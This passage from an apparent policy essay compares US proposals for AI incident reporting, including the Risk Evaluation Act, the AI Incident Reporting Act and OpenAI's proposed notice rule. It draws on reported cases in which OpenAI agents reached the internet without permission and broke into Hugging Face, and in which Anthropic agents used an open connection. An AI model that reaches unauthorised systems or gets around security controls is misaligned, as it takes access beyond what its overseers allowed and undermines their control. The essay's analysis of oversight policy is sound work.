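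The bigger obstacle so far has been getting answers, which better labels would not have solved. Casar called OpenAI's reply of 31 August insufficient. OpenAI had not released the logs or the task prompt, or said how many times models had reached the internet without permission. Blumenthal and Casar both objected to the short period that OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine, although Casar gave it as 26 June to 13 July rather than a single week.

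### Proposals before Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is mainly about what models might do. According to a summary from Blumenthal's office, developers of advanced AI would have to give the Department of Energy information about a system before deploying it. The department would also collect data on the likelihood of adverse incidents, such as a loss of control. Blumenthal cites the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason to pass the bill. But OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the hacking, so a check tied to deployment could have missed that model.

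Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack. According to CNAS, the act would require disclosure of significant AI risks and incidents. CNAS wants companies to report on their security practices and monitoring as well, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, as OpenAI's slow discovery of the attack showed.

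OpenAI also asked Congress for regulation. According to The Next Web, its proposal included a requirement for written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls. Unlike the state laws, this requirement would not depend on a death or a billion dollars in losses, and it would have covered the agents' first unauthorised access to the internet in May. However, it might not have covered Anthropic's first three incidents, because a model that uses an open connection doesn't circumvent a control.

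| Proposal | Model conduct | Company security |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, including loss of control | Not its main concern |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, for significant incidents | Depends on how broadly it defines an incident |
| CNAS's recommendations | Yes, including internal models | Yes, including monitoring |
| OpenAI's proposed notice | Yes, if the model gets around a control | Only when a model gets around it |

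None of these would require a report about an exposed chat database like DeepSeek's, unless "incident" were interpreted to include one. This omission is defensible because a general data-breach law can cover an exposed database whether or not the product uses AI.

### How much confused reporting shaped the rules

The EU AI Act, SB 53 and the original RAISE Act all predate the July headlines, so the headlines can't have influenced them. Earlier confusion between model misbehaviour and ordinary insecurity may have played some part, but the definitions don't show it. They are fairly precise about weights, control and physical harm. Their main weakness is thresholds so high that a model can break into a company without meeting them, which is a different problem from confusing the two kinds of failure.

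Press reports influenced the inquiries. The 15 attorneys general took much of their account from Reuters and other outlets, and Alabama quoted a Reuters article in its request for the agents' notes. Blumenthal's citations included a discussion thread on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. But the officials mostly borrowed details about the event, which led them to ask about the model and the infrastructure together.

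Several of the House members' 23 questions match, almost word for word, those that Covino and colleagues suggested for Congress in a memo. One is whether OpenAI identified the breach before or after Hugging Face detected it. Another is how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised boundary. The House members probably took these questions from the memo. If so, expert advice may have made them less likely to be misled by the worst headlines.

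Some coverage of the inquiries confused model misbehaviour with ordinary computer insecurity. CBS News wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported agents that "escaped testing environments", although Anthropic's agents had mostly used a connection that was already open. There is no sign that the FTC made the same mistake.

Officials used misleading labels but then mostly asked sensible questions, so the evidence doesn't support a strong claim that confused reporting distorted these measures.

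There is also a good reason to keep the first report broad. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their explanations of their incidents after weeks of investigation. If they had needed to decide whether a model or a network was at fault before choosing a form, both could have filed the wrong one in good faith. A company that wanted to avoid attention could also have used the uncertainty as an excuse to file nothing.

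Under a broad duty, companies may send in so many minor reports that an agency with CAISI's budget can't read them all, and a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear shouldn't take staff time away from a break-in at another company. A sensible law would require companies to report serious incidents whatever their cause, for example whenever a model reaches a system that nobody authorised it to use. That would cover OpenAI's agents in May, Claude's use of an open connection and the UK institute's agents, whether or not anyone had yet been hurt.

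The company could explain the cause later. The EU code and NIS2 already allow this through a quick first report followed by a fuller one. An agency could use the fuller reports to count model failures, infrastructure failures and mixed failures separately.
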